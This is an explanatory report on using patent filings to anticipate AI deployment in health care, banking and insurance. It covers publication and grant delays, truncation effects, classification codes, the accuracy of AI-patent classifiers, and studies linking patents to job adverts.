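# Patent Filings as Early Indicators of AI Use in Health Care, Finance and Insurance

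## How a patent filing could give early warning of AI in use

A patent is a legal right, usually lasting twenty years from filing, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the applicant has to describe the invention in writing, and the patent office publishes the description. Each published application has a date, a technical description and a subject label, and anyone can read it for free. Few other public records of what companies are working on have all of these features, so economists have long used patents to track new technology. Forecasters now search them for signs of where artificial intelligence (AI) will be used next.

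Health care, banking and insurance are useful sectors for testing whether patent filings give early warning of AI use. Their regulators keep lists, run surveys and examine firms, so there is often an independent record to check a patent-based forecast against.

A company that files for a patent on software that reads chest scans probably means to sell such software, and it usually files before it sells. The filing can therefore give early warning, but the timing is hard to judge because applications are secret at first and people apply the word "use" to several events that can be years apart.

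### The life of one application

Suppose a company has written software to spot strokes on brain scans. In January 2022 it files a provisional application with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a cheap placeholder that lapses after 12 months. According to the USPTO's *Provisional Application for Patent*, the application needs a written description but no formal claims (the numbered sentences that define what others may not do without permission). No examiner reads it. The filing gives the company a priority date, which is the earliest date the invention can claim, and a year to find out whether the invention has a commercial future before paying for a full application.

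A forecaster cannot see the application at this stage, and will never see it if the company loses interest during 2022. The office does not publish provisional applications or applications that are no longer pending, as BlueIron IP's *What are the exceptions to the 18-month publication rule for patent applications?* explains.

In January 2023, just inside the deadline, the stroke company files the full application, with claims, and refers back to the provisional one. The office publishes it in July 2023. US law sets publication at about 18 months from the priority date, and most other countries do the same. The delay is easy to misread because people count from different dates. IPWatchdog's *The Myth of the 18-Month Delay in Publishing Patent Applications* (2015) found that 55% of the applications published in June 2015 had appeared within 12 months of filing. That count runs from each application's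 own US filing date, and many applications rest on an earlier filing. The stroke company's full application becomes public six months after its own filing date and 18 months after the priority date, and the 18-month figure is the one that matters for early warning.

IPWatchdog also found a bump at 23 and 24 months, from applications that started on the international route and later entered the US system. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which runs that route, normally publishes them at 18 months, so a forecaster who reads only US publications sees them about half a year later than necessary.

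The published application, available in July 2023, gives the first real look at the filing. It contains the description, the claims the company is seeking, the inventors' names and usually the owner's name. It also has classification codes, which patent offices attach to show the technical subject (G16H, for instance, covers health informatics). It doesn't show whether a product exists or whether any hospital wants one.

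Some applicants can prevent their applications from being published at 18 months. Under the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must ask on the day of filing and certify that it has not filed, and will not file, for the same invention anywhere that publishes at 18 months. It must actually intend not to file in those places, rather than merely have no plans yet to do so. The application then stays secret until the patent is granted. Most applicants who could do this have let publication go ahead, though secrecy has been more popular in computing than in chemistry. Still, a bank or health insurer that operates only in the United States has little reason to patent abroad, so the option is open to the firms that a forecaster of finance would most like to watch.

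The application then waits for an examiner. The USPTO (2026) counted 776,995 applications waiting in April 2026, down from a high of 837,928 in January 2025. The first substantive reply took an average of 22 months in June 2026, according to Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026). After that reply, the examiner and applicant usually argue over the claims, which often become narrower. In *The Real-Time View*, Crouch (2026) puts the time to a final outcome at two to four years for an application filed in 2020, and the share of resolved applications that become patents at about 75%. The USPTO's published average waits can look shorter because one of the standard figures in its *Patents data at a glance* leaves out every application in which the applicant requested further examination.

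At the 2026 pace, the stroke company would get its first reply around November 2024 and a patent in 2025 at the earliest. The grant is useful to a forecaster who wants to know which claims survived, but it comes very late as a warning.

### Truncation

Because of these delays, recent patent counts fall even when firms are filing more than ever. This effect is called truncation, and mistaking it for a real decline is probably the easiest error to make with patent data. The table below uses invented numbers for a field in which firms file 20 more applications each year than the year before. An analyst counts the applications by priority year at the end of December 2026. The example assumes that filings arrive evenly through the year and that no firm opts out of publication.

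| Priority year | Applications filed | Public by end of 2026 | Granted by end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 2023 | 120 | 120 | 25 |
| 2024 | 140 | 140 | 3 |
| 2025 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| 2026 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Delays in publication and granting make AI patenting falsely appear to have declined. Only applications with priority dates up to June 2025 are public, so counts of published applications seem to show a boom that ended in 2024. Counts of grants seem to show a decline since 2022, and this error lasts longer because patents take years to be granted.

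Analysts usually end a count by priority date at the last complete year, here 2024, which leaves the newest data point two years old. Counting by publication date avoids the gap at the end of the series and makes the data look more recent, but the information is just as old, because applications published during 2026 have priority dates between July 2024 and June 2025.

Careful analysts warn readers when recent patent data are incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence Related Inventions* (Silvestre and Lam, 2023), a study of AI patents for the Royal Society dated May 2023, includes a note with its charts that the data for 2021 to 2023 were incomplete. Headline totals rarely come with such a note. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reported a record from the patent data firm IFI CLAIMS. Companies often apply several years before a patent is granted, so the record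 mostly reflects what they were working on before they applied, rather than their current work.

### Invention, authorisation, launch and routine use

At least four events could count as the arrival of AI in a hospital or bank, and each leaves a different trace.

Invention happens when somebody has a method that works well enough to describe, and the patent application records it. Authorisation is a regulator's permission to market a product. Launch is the first sale, which shows up in press releases and contracts. Deployment is the use of a system in a firm's or hospital's ordinary work, as distinct from a pilot. Most forecasters care about deployment, but it is the hardest of the four to observe, since a hospital has no duty to announce that its radiologists now use the software every day.

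Authorisation is much easier to date than actual use, so researchers tend to rely on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI devices it has authorised, described in its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, with a company name and a date for each. When it launched the list, the FDA warned that it was not comprehensive. The larger problem is that a company can win authorisation and then sell nothing, or sell to a hospital that tries the software on one ward and then stops using it.

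Some of these events may also be skipped or come in a different order. A bank that builds its own fraud model goes straight from invention to routine use, with no authorisation and no sale. A sale can even come before the patent filing. The USPTO's guide to provisional applications explains that US law gives an inventor 12 months after first offering a product for sale to file for a patent on it. A product could therefore be on the market for 12 months before its priority date and another 18 before the application became public, so customers could know about it for 30 months while a patent search would miss it. Selling before filing may forfeit the chance of patents abroad, so it should be uncommon among companies with international plans.

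### Who has to approve what

**Health care.** The US FDA authorises medical devices by three routes: 510(k) clearance for a product much like one already on sale, De Novo for a new kind of product with lower risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest products. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) classifies software that analyses a medical image, or a signal such as a heart trace, as a device. Software that works from ordinary medical records and suggests options to a clinician can fall outside device rules if the clinician can check the basis of each suggestion. Some tools that write up clinical notes also fall outside them as administrative support, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds the boundary unclear.

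US banks do not need a regulator's approval before using an AI model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, describes banks validating their own models, generally before first use. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Examiners look at AI during ordinary supervision, after banks have started using it.

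State insurance departments, rather than a federal agency, supervise US insurers. Many states require insurers to file their prices, and sometimes the models behind them, and some states must approve certain prices before insurers can charge them. Insurers generally don't need advance permission to use AI to sort claims, look for fraud or answer customers.

Bank examiners have recently become much more active on AI. Every routine federal bank examination now includes questions about AI, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) covers a similar set of questions for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, followed in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining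 AI that banks already use in their normal business. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI, taken from an executive order, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no new expectations for banks.

A forecaster can match a patent for a scan-reading device to the device's public authorisation date, but a bank's credit model or an insurer's claims tool has no such date. Examiners may learn a great deal about these tools, but they do not normally publish what they find at individual banks.

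### Deployment lag and usable lead

The deployment lag is the time from a patent's priority date to the deployment of what it describes. A forecaster cannot use all of it, because for the first 18 months or so the application is secret. What remains is the usable lead:

usable lead = deployment lag − publication delay

Suppose the FDA clears the stroke company's software in March 2024. The patent application has a priority date of January 2022 and became public in July 2023. If clearance stands in for deployment, the lag from priority date to deployment is 26 months, and the usable lead from publication to deployment is 8 months.

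A usable lead of eight months is short, and the figure depends heavily on the endpoint chosen. If the first hospital starts using the software routinely in January 2025, the lag to that date is 36 months and the usable lead is 18. Studies that stop at authorisation will therefore tend to understate how much warning there was of routine use. They also count products that never reached routine use, which makes patents look more reliable than they are.

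The usable lead can also be negative. If a firm deploys a system 12 months after first filing, the application is published six months after the system starts running. That pace is plausible for software that needs no authorisation, such as a customer-service assistant that an insurer builds on another company's language model. On timing alone, then, patents should give more warning of AI in medical devices than of AI in bank and insurance back offices, because slow regulatory review delays the product while the application becomes public.

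### Why filings might track use, and why they might not

There are two reasons to expect a link between patent filings and AI use. First, a company pays little for a provisional application but must decide within a year whether to spend more, so the applications that become public are ones it thought worth the further expense. Second, the law requires a written description of a specific invention, and companies mostly describe things they are building or hope to build.

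However, many AI systems never appear in a patent filing. A bank's fraud model runs on the bank's own computers, where competitors cannot inspect it, and a patent would reveal how it works to competitors and fraudsters. Keeping the model secret is cheaper than patenting it and probably safer. A forecaster who relies on patents will miss these systems.

Patent counts are wrong in a different way when banks buy AI instead of developing it. The Federal Reserve describes banks' use of vendor products, including complete models, as widespread. If a software vendor holds one patent and sells to 300 banks, the patent record has one filing from the vendor and none from the banks. A count of patents by bank would then show no AI at 300 banks that use it every day. A count by technology would include the vendor's patent, but it would not show whether the vendor had 300 customers or none.

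Patent filings can also give false alarms. Some companies file to block rivals or gain bargaining power, with no product in mind. Court rulings on what kinds of software a patent can cover can raise or lower the number of filings without any change in how hospitals and banks use AI.

### Three tests

There are good arguments on both sides, so settling the question requires data. Three tests are worth applying, from easiest to hardest.

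If patent filings give early warning, they should come before deployment by more than the publication delay. Showing only that a filing came before deployment is almost no evidence, because a US inventor who waits more than a year after first sale loses the right to a patent. For almost any patented product, the filing will therefore come before the sale or shortly after it, whether or not patents predict anything. Tracing products in use back to earlier patents also ignores all the patents that never led to a product in use.

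If patent filings are a useful indicator, firms or technologies with more filings should show more deployment than those with fewer. Suppose 8 out of 10 insurers with AI patents use AI in claims handling, but 7 out of 10 insurers without patents do too. Having a patent would then be only weakly associated with use. Firm size is the main confounder, because large firms file more patents and also deploy more technology of every kind, so the comparison is only informative among firms of similar size.

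**Added value.** Filings should improve a forecast that already uses past deployment. AI use tends to grow fairly smoothly, so last year's level and growth rate already give a respectable forecast for next year. In its simplest form the test compares two equations, where D is the share of firms using AI in a given year and P is the number of applications:

- D(next year) = a + b × D(this year)
- D(next year) = a + b × D(this year) + c × P(public by this year)

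Patents pass the test if the second equation makes smaller errors than the first on years that the analyst did not use to estimate a, b and c. In that equation, P must include only applications that were public at the time of the forecast. An analyst in 2026 who tests a forecast for 2023 can download every application with a 2022 priority date, but most of these were still secret when the forecast would have been made, so including them would give the test information that no forecaster had.

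Besides past deployment, companies' sales expectations might also rival patent filings as a predictor of AI use. Some popular reasoning about AI patents uses expected market growth to predict filings, rather than the reverse. Silvestre and Lam expected filings to keep rising because forecasters expected the global AI market to grow by 37.3% a year until 2030. If companies file more because they already expect sales, a forecaster who could see those expectations directly would have less need of the patents.

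## Counting AI patents by code and by text

These tests require a count of AI patents in health care, finance or insurance, and no official list exists. Analysts have to decide whether each patent involves AI and which sector it serves. Classification codes help with both decisions, and software that analyzes the patent text can fill some of the gaps. Different methods give very different counts, so it matters which one a chart uses.

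### What the codes cover

The US and European patent offices both use the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), whose codes start with a letter for a broad subject and get narrower with each added part. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (Erana and Finlayson, 2024) gives the example of spades and shovels, coded A01B 1/02, where A stands for human necessities, A01 for agriculture and A01B for working the soil. Offices use the codes to send each application to an examiner with the right expertise, and software now does most of the sorting.

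These codes matter most for AI in the three sectors:

| Code | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| G06N | AI methods, including neural networks and machine learning |
| G16H | Health informatics |
| G06Q 20 | Payment systems |
| G06Q 40 | Finance, insurance and tax |
| G06Q 40/08 | Insurance only |

One application can carry several codes. The stroke company's application would probably have at least G16H 50/20 for computer-aided diagnosis, G06N 3/08 for training a neural network and G06T 7/0012 for analysing medical images. Adding up the totals for these three codes would count it three times. The USPTO typically picks one code as primary and lists the rest as secondary, so an analyst who looks only at primary codes might put the application under image analysis and leave it out of a count of health patents.

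Including secondary codes can change a patent count a great deal. In *Financial Innovation in the 21st Century*, Lerner, Seru and colleagues (2021) looked for US finance patents filed between 2000 and 2018. They found 17,511 with a primary code in payments or finance, and another 12,010, spread over nine other subclasses, with only a secondary code in those areas. Many blockchain patents are classified under cryptography.

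Health patents can also get an industry label other than health. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups similar patents into clusters and uses the patents' codes to give each cluster an industry label. One cluster has 2,717 patents on processing images of human lungs, mainly to find nodules, and between half and three quarters of them involve AI. Its label is "Optics, Photography, Semiconductors, Electronics", so a count of health patents based on industry labels would miss the whole cluster.

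Codes also change over time. The US moved to the CPC in January 2013, and Lerner and colleagues warn that the CPC codes on older US patents come from a statistical conversion and may contain errors. The USPTO's economists had trouble updating their AI dataset because many of the codes they had used a few years earlier no longer existed. A sudden rise in patents under one code may therefore only mean that patent offices have redefined the category.

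### Four definitions of an AI patent

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applies four methods of counting AI patents to all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. One method comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and another from the USPTO.

| Method | What makes a patent count as AI | Patents found | Growth, 2010 to 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
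| Keywords | Terms such as "machine learning" or "computer vision" | 54,145 | 377% |
| Science | Citations to AI research | 178,004 | 91% |
| WIPO | Keywords combined with classification codes | 158,652 | 302% |
| USPTO | A model trained on patent text and citations | 595,047 | 107% |

AI accounted for 3% to 17% of US patents granted in 2019, depending on the method. Only 10,062 patents appeared in the results of all four methods, or 1.37% of the 732,000 that appeared in at least one. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study with a longer keyword list, reported an overlap of 1.36%.

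The overlap is low partly because the keyword search found so few patents. Even if the other methods had found every one of them, the overlap could not have exceeded about 7%. But only 19% of the keyword patents were in all four sets, and any two methods agreed on at most a fifth of the patents that either found.

The two methods differ on the growth of AI patents as well as on their number. Annual AI patents rose almost fivefold during the 2010s by the keyword method but only about doubled by the USPTO method. For forecasting, the difference in growth is the more serious problem, because a count that is always three times too high still shows the right trend. Someone using patents to forecast AI use in 2019 could have reported either a boom or a slowdown, depending on which published method they chose.

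The method also affects which sectors appear to be involved. Drug manufacturers own 17% of the patents found through science citations, but about 1% of those found by each of the other methods. Hötte and colleagues advise researchers to use several definitions before drawing conclusions. This is good advice, but it gives forecasters a range of results without a way to choose among them.

### How the patent office's model works

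The USPTO's AI Patent Dataset is the largest of the four sets, and many economists use it. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which covers 15.4 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. The dataset divides AI into eight kinds, such as machine learning, computer vision and speech, and has a separate model for each.

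Training starts with a seed set of documents that are almost certainly about AI. The team included only documents that four classification systems all placed in the same kind of AI. The seed set for machine learning has 1,045 documents. The team then drew an "anti-seed" set of about 15,000 documents that are almost certainly about something else. These do not cite the seeds or belong to the same patent families, and they mostly have different codes.

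Training a model only on these two sets leaves out the difficult cases, which was a weakness of the original 2021 version. For the update, graduate students at Florida International University labelled 1,147 documents close to the line between AI and not-AI. The team also added documents that patent examiners had labelled earlier and some AI patents published from 2019 onwards.

BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent documents, then converts the words of the abstract and claims into numbers that reflect their meaning in context. A second neural network uses these numbers to give the document a score between 0 and 1 for each of eight kinds of AI. A document counts as AI if any of these scores reaches a chosen cut-off.

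The cut-off that the team suggests for counting AI patents is 86%. It is easy to mistake this for an accuracy score, but it is only the score a document needs in order to count. The reasoning behind it uses two standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are AI. Recall is the share of real AI documents that the model flags. The number of correctly flagged documents can be written in two ways, which gives:

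true number of AI documents × recall = number flagged × precision

If precision equals recall, the number of patents a model flags equals the true number, because the false alarms exactly replace the misses. Suppose there are 100 real AI patents, recall is 80% and precision is 50%. The model then flags 160 patents, so the count is 60% too high. If both were 50%, the model would flag 100, which is the right total even though half of those patents are not AI patents.

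In the original version, precision and recall were equal at a cut-off of 35%. The team could not repeat that calculation for the update because the test documents had gone into the new training data. Instead, they looked for the cut-off at which the new model classifies about as many documents as AI as the old one did at 35%. This was 81% for 2000 to 2014 and 90% from 2017 onwards, and 86% is roughly the midpoint.

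A fixed cut-off of 86% gives fewer AI documents than the benchmark in the early years and more in the later ones, so growth looks somewhat steeper. Analysts measuring a trend should check that it holds at both 81% and 90%.

The dataset has no sector labels, because the team chose to look for AI wherever it appears. To find AI patents in insurance, an analyst has to combine the AI scores with classification codes or another filter.

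### Why one model scores 40% and another 97%

When patent examiners checked the original model on 368 documents from outside its training data, precision was 40.5% and recall 37.5%. These rates imply that the model flagged 37 documents, of which 15 were really about AI, and missed another 25 that were. With so few flagged documents, reclassifying one would change precision by almost three points.

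The update is better, though nobody has measured by how much on a random sample. Of the documents that either version flags, 55% are flagged by only one. Pairolero and colleagues checked a sample of these disagreements from 2019 and found precision of 68% and recall of 79% for the new model, against 50% and 21% for the old one. They also checked 300 documents that only the new model had flagged. Reviewers agreed with the flag 39% of the time, but the rate was 59% for one reviewer and 20% for another.

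That spread suggests that much of the problem is the definition of AI. Many patents describe software that receives a signal, processes it and sends out a result, and people disagree about when such software counts as AI. Even specialist examiners had a precision of only 35% on a random sample, with recall of 82%. A model trained on such labels cannot be much more consistent than the people who wrote them.

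Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report far higher scores in *AI Patents in the United States and China*. They took PatentSBERTa, another language model trained on patents, and trained it further on the USPTO's seed and anti-seed documents, holding back a fifth for testing. On that fifth, precision was 97.0% and recall 91.3%. They compare these figures with the original USPTO model's 40.5% and 37.5% and conclude that their model is much better.

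The comparison is unfair to the USPTO because Fang and colleagues tested on clear-cut cases, about a fifth of which were AI, while the USPTO's figures come from a random sample that includes many borderline ones. Erana and Finlayson tested models on 1,149 patents near the boundary, labelled by students, as well as on the usual seeds and anti-seeds. An earlier system's reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were above 0.95 on easy cases, but it scored about 0.6 on the hard ones. Their improved system scored 0.69 on the hard ones. The precision of the 2026 model on ordinary patents is probably well below 97%.

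The new model may still be an improvement. Fang and colleagues compared the patents on which the two models differ with a reference group that both models classify as AI. The patents that only the new model flags have stronger citation links to the reference group than those that only the old model flags, and in nearly every kind of AI their vocabulary is closer to it. The total is also plausible, because the new model flags 876,668 of the 7.7 million US patents granted since 1976, or 11%, and examiners found about the same share in the random sample of 368.

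The new model mainly adds a single measure for US and Chinese patents. The USPTO dataset covers only US documents, while Fang and colleagues also applied their model to Chinese patents, using English versions of the abstracts and claims. It identified 651,630 Chinese patents granted between 2010 and 2023 as AI patents. In 2023 China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States 48,197, but the AI share of all patents was almost the same, at 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States. China's higher count therefore mostly reflects how many patents of every kind it grants, and is weak evidence of which country's hospitals or banks use more AI.

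Truncation also affects these data, because both the four-method comparison and the US–China study count granted patents. In the US–China data, US patents on language processing peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then fell moderately. Applications for most of the patents granted by 2023 were filed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the fall is almost no evidence about the wave of language-model products that followed.

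### Filtering for finance

Text models can also sort patents by sector. Lerner and colleagues built one for finance, training it to distinguish patents with a primary code in payments or finance from patents with other business codes in the same subclass, G06Q. Given only titles and abstracts, the model identified 98% of the finance patents but wrongly flagged about 70% of the others. Using the full written description and the inventors' names worked much better. The final model identified 89.9% of the finance patents (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly rejected 90.0% of the others (its specificity).

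A filter that is right 90% of the time in both directions sounds reliable. How reliable it is in practice depends on how common finance patents are in the pile it searches:

precision = (sensitivity × share relevant) ÷ (sensitivity × share relevant + (1 − specificity) × share irrelevant)

The table shows the result for 10,000 patents and a filter with 90% on both measures.

| Share that is relevant | Relevant patents found | False alarms | Precision |
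| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 27% | 2,430 | 730 | 77% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

Finance patents made up about 27% of the test data but well under 1% of all US patents, so most of the patents the filter flagged in the full record would not be finance patents.

Lerner and colleagues avoided this by filtering on codes first. They accepted all 17,511 patents with a primary code in payments or finance. They ran the model only on the 12,010 other patents that had such a code as a secondary one, and it flagged 6,777 of them. This gave 24,288 finance patents, before they dropped a few they could not classify.

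A research assistant then read samples to check the results. Among patents with a primary finance code that the model also called financial, 231 of 254 (91%) were about finance. Among patents that the model added from other subclasses, only 23 of 67 (34%) were. The paper calls the final list "broad and perhaps over-inclusive", and the samples imply that roughly 70% of it is about finance.

The 34% precision is lower than the arithmetic above would predict. The samples suggest that about a fifth of the 12,010 patents were financial, so a 90% filter should have reached a precision of around 70%. The model's 90% specificity probably did not carry over because its training data included no finance patents from outside G06Q. Published accuracy figures apply to patents like those in the test, so an analyst who uses a filter in a new field needs to check a fresh sample by hand.

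Sorting patents by the owner's name is a poor substitute. Lerner and colleagues collected 1,065 patents owned by well-known financial technology firms, and only 32% were on their list of financial patents. The assistant read 101 of the rest and found that six were financial. The payments company Square, for example, owns a website builder whose patents are mostly about web design.

For insurance, the finance patents were split by function using keywords, which were searched for in the abstract first and in the full text only if the abstract had no match. An analyst who wants AI patents in insurance needs both a step like this and an AI filter, and the errors from the two compound. If 40% of the patents flagged as AI are AI and 70% of those flagged as finance are finance, about 28% of the combined list would be both, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated.

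### What a code can and cannot predict

A sector code shows the use the applicant described. An application with both G06N and G16H is good evidence that somebody thought an AI method was worth protecting for a medical purpose. The code is also available when the application is published, whereas the USPTO dataset ends with documents published in 2023, so its newest inventions mostly have priority dates no later than mid-2022. For early warning, a simple search for applications with both an AI code and a sector code, with the results checked by hand, may well be more useful than a better model that runs on old data.

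Patent codes are a poor guide to where general-purpose AI is used. A patent on a better way to train language models would get G06N and perhaps a code for language processing, but examiners would have no reason to give it a health or finance code. If a hospital later uses a model trained this way to draft clinical notes and a bank uses it to answer customers, neither use will show up in a count of patents by sector code. This gap has probably grown as more firms buy general models and adapt them. Codes should therefore be a better guide to AI in specialised products, such as software that reads scans, than to AI in the office work of banks and insurers.

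Patent data can be used to separate general AI from AI built into products. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) combined codes, keywords and text analysis to split patents from 1980 to 2019 into core AI, traditional robots and robots with AI. The three series followed different paths, and patents on robots with AI accelerated sharply from the early 2010s. A similar split for health or finance would give forecasters a series closer to actual products than the total number of AI patents.

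None of these measurement studies tests whether sectors or firms with more AI-coded patents later used more AI. This is partly because it is difficult to find a separate measure of AI use to test against. Guidetti and colleagues point out that economists usually measure robots by the number firms have installed, but AI by the number of patents inventors have obtained.

The closest thing to a test comes from research on finance patents by Lerner and colleagues. They compared US commercial banks' patent applications from 2010 to 2017 with their spending on software and communications, both relative to revenue. Banks that spent more also applied for more patents. Much of this link came from lasting differences between banks, since the estimate fell from 0.090 to 0.034 after controlling for differences between banks and between years, and it was then significant only at the 10% level. The results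 show that finance patents go along with investment in technology. They cannot show that the patents come first, because the comparison used spending and patents from the same year, or that the investment was in AI, because the spending covered all kinds of software.

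## How long after patenting a technology comes into use: economy-wide studies

The comparison of banks' patents with their software spending could not show which came first. To measure a lag, a study needs dates for both the patents and what followed them. A few studies of whole industries or economies have these dates, and their estimates range from two years to more than fifty. The estimates differ mainly because the studies measure the time between different events.

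### Following phrases from patents to job adverts

To track new technologies, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) searched the full text of about three million US patents for phrases that were new to the language, then looked for the same phrases in job adverts and companies' calls with investors. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their study, *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, in 2025.

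US inventors applied for the patents between 1976 and 2014. The team used two-word phrases because they are less ambiguous than single words ("cloud computing" rather than "cloud"), then narrowed the list in steps.

| Filter | Phrases left |
| --- | --- |
| Appears at least twice in a patent | 17 million |
| Absent from a large sample of American English up to 1970 | 1.5 million |
| Appears in patents with at least 1,000 citations in total | 36,563 |
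| Matches a Wikipedia page that describes a technology | 4,277 |
| Has an emergence year after 1976 | 1,899 |
| Appears in at least 1,000 job adverts | 835 |

Each patent's citations are weighted relative to the average for patents of the same class and year. The Wikipedia filter uses section headings to identify pages about technologies. These pages tend to have sections on "applications", "types" or "operation", while pages about diseases or management ideas tend to have sections on "symptoms" or "business model". The filter removes phrases such as "Parkinson's disease" and "performance metrics", which are common in patents but do not name technologies.

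The 1,899 phrases with an emergence year belong to 1,286 technologies, since several phrases can share a Wikipedia page. Some entries are odd, such as "financial instrument", the leading technology for 1993. Team members read through the 276 technologies that came up most often in investor calls and rejected 63, but removing these hardly changed the results.

A technology's emergence year is when its patenting took off. To find it, Kalyani and colleagues counted the citation-weighted patents mentioning a phrase in each year and smoothed the counts with a five-year moving average. The emergence year is the first year in which the phrase reaches 100 weighted patents and the smoothed count then grows by at least 10% in each of the next five years. "Digital video", for example, has an emergence year of 1986 because its count grew that fast every year through 1991. For machine learning, Kalyani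 and colleagues give 1994 in their text but 1992 in two tables.

To see what happened next, the team used about 200 million online job adverts from 2010 to 2019, 51 million of which mention at least one of the technologies. They also used transcripts of 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors.

Technologies mentioned in more job adverts also tend to be mentioned in more earnings calls. The number of adverts explains 57% of the variation in the number of calls, with both on logarithmic scales. This gives some support for using job adverts to measure commercial importance. It doesn't show whether patents give early warning, because the comparison doesn't involve patents or timing.

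### What "more than 50 years" measures

The study's best-known result is that new technologies take around 50 years to spread fully across the United States. For each technology, the team divided each urban area's share of the job adverts that mention it by the area's share of all job adverts. If Boston posts 2% of all adverts but 6% of those that mention a technology, its normalised share is 3. The team then measured how much this figure varies across 917 urban areas using the coefficient of variation, which is zero when a technology's jobs are spread exactly like jobs in general.

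years to even spread = concentration in the emergence year ÷ fall in concentration per year

Following the same phrases over time gives an estimate of 54 years (8.27 ÷ 0.153). Other versions of the calculation give 51 to 96 years. All of these figures are extrapolations, because the adverts cover only ten years and there was little data on technologies more than 30 years old. By age 30, concentration had fallen by a little over a third.

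Jobs involving a technology become evenly spread across the country much later than the technology is deployed. Hospitals could be using scan-reading software, for example, long before jobs involving it are as common in rural Montana as in Boston. The study also can't show how long the first adverts took to appear, because its earliest adverts are from 2007 and its main results use only those from 2010 onwards. Machine learning's emergence year was 13 years before 2007.

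The results on skills are similar. In the emergence year, about 57% of jobs whose adverts mention a new technology require a degree, and 30 years later about 50% still do. By comparison, 30% of people in the 2015 census survey that the team used had a degree. The team inferred degree requirements from the education of people in each occupation, not from the adverts. If adverts for less skilled jobs show that a technology has become routine, technologies become routine very slowly.

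Adverts for using a technology are closer to deployment than adverts for developing it, so the team tried to separate the two by looking for words such as "research" or "to design" near the technology's name. Concentration fell by 3.6% a year for use adverts and 1.4% a year for research, development and production adverts. The sorting is rough. In a check of 1,000 adverts, it was right for 68% of the use adverts and 63% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

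### Spread across industries

Kalyani and colleagues did not report separate results for health care, finance or insurance, but they found hardly any spread across industries in general. Concentration by industry fell by about 0.4% a year, too little to distinguish from no change, while concentration by location fell by 1.8% and concentration by firm by 1.6%. The industry data are one of the weaker parts of the dataset because only 41% of the adverts had an industry code.

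The team also identified each technology's "pioneer" industries, those whose companies owned most of the early patents. They normalised each industry's share of the technology's adverts so that 1 would be proportionate to the industry's size. In the emergence year, this share was about 6.5 points higher in pioneer industries than in others, and the gap showed no clear decline as the technology aged.

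This is the study's best evidence that patents can show which industry will hire for a technology. But the study uses the industry of the company that owns the patents, which may not be the industry that uses the invention. For software that reads scans, the pioneers would probably be device makers and software companies, while the users would be hospitals. The same is true when banks buy AI from vendors. The result therefore supports forecasts of who will build a technology more than who will use it.

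### What a forecaster could have known at the time

Nobody could have used the study's rule in 1994 to tell that machine learning had just emerged. The rule requires growth through 1999, and the smoothed figure for 1999 is an average of 1997 to 2001. The study also counts only granted patents, which adds a delay of two years or more, so nobody could have applied the rule before around 2003. Even then, the result might have been different, because the study weighted patents by the citations they had received by 2018.

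Even with this delay, the warning would not have come too late. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) counted US job adverts that asked for AI skills. These made up 0.07% of adverts in 2007. The share rose steadily until 2016, then grew faster and reached 0.75% in 2019. A forecaster who spotted machine learning's emergence in 2003 would have been 13 years ahead of the acceleration, but could not have told from the patent record that the wait would be so long.

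Machine learning is also an example chosen with hindsight. Each filter in the table removes phrases that a forecaster would have had to consider. Many of the 1.5 million new phrases never named a technology, but some must have named technologies that failed, and the filters would have removed those because they lacked citations or a Wikipedia page. Filtering was reasonable for Kalyani and colleagues, who set out to describe how successful technologies spread, but forecasters can't use the study to estimate how often a technology fails after a burst of patenting.

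In the last step in the table, the team left 1,064 of the 1,899 phrases whose patents were highly cited and growing fast out of its main calculations, because each appeared in fewer than 1,000 of about 200 million job adverts. This suggests that employers rarely mentioned more than half of the phrases that passed every patent test. It is only a rough guide, since some of these are probably technical terms that employers rarely use, and some technologies may have come and gone before 2010.

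The number of patents isn't much help in picking the winners either. The study's averages by technology are:

| Earnings calls mentioning the technology | Average patents | Average job adverts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 | 7,682 | 141,634 |
| 10 to 99 | 4,287 | 26,128 |
| Fewer than 10 | 3,005 | 1,165 |

The top group has about 2.6 times as many patents as the bottom group but more than 120 times as many adverts. The citation filter exaggerates this contrast because it removes technologies with few patents. Across the wider set of new phrases, Kalyani and colleagues found a strong correlation between patents and adverts. But among technologies that already have a few thousand patents, the number of patents is a poor guide to how large the market will be.

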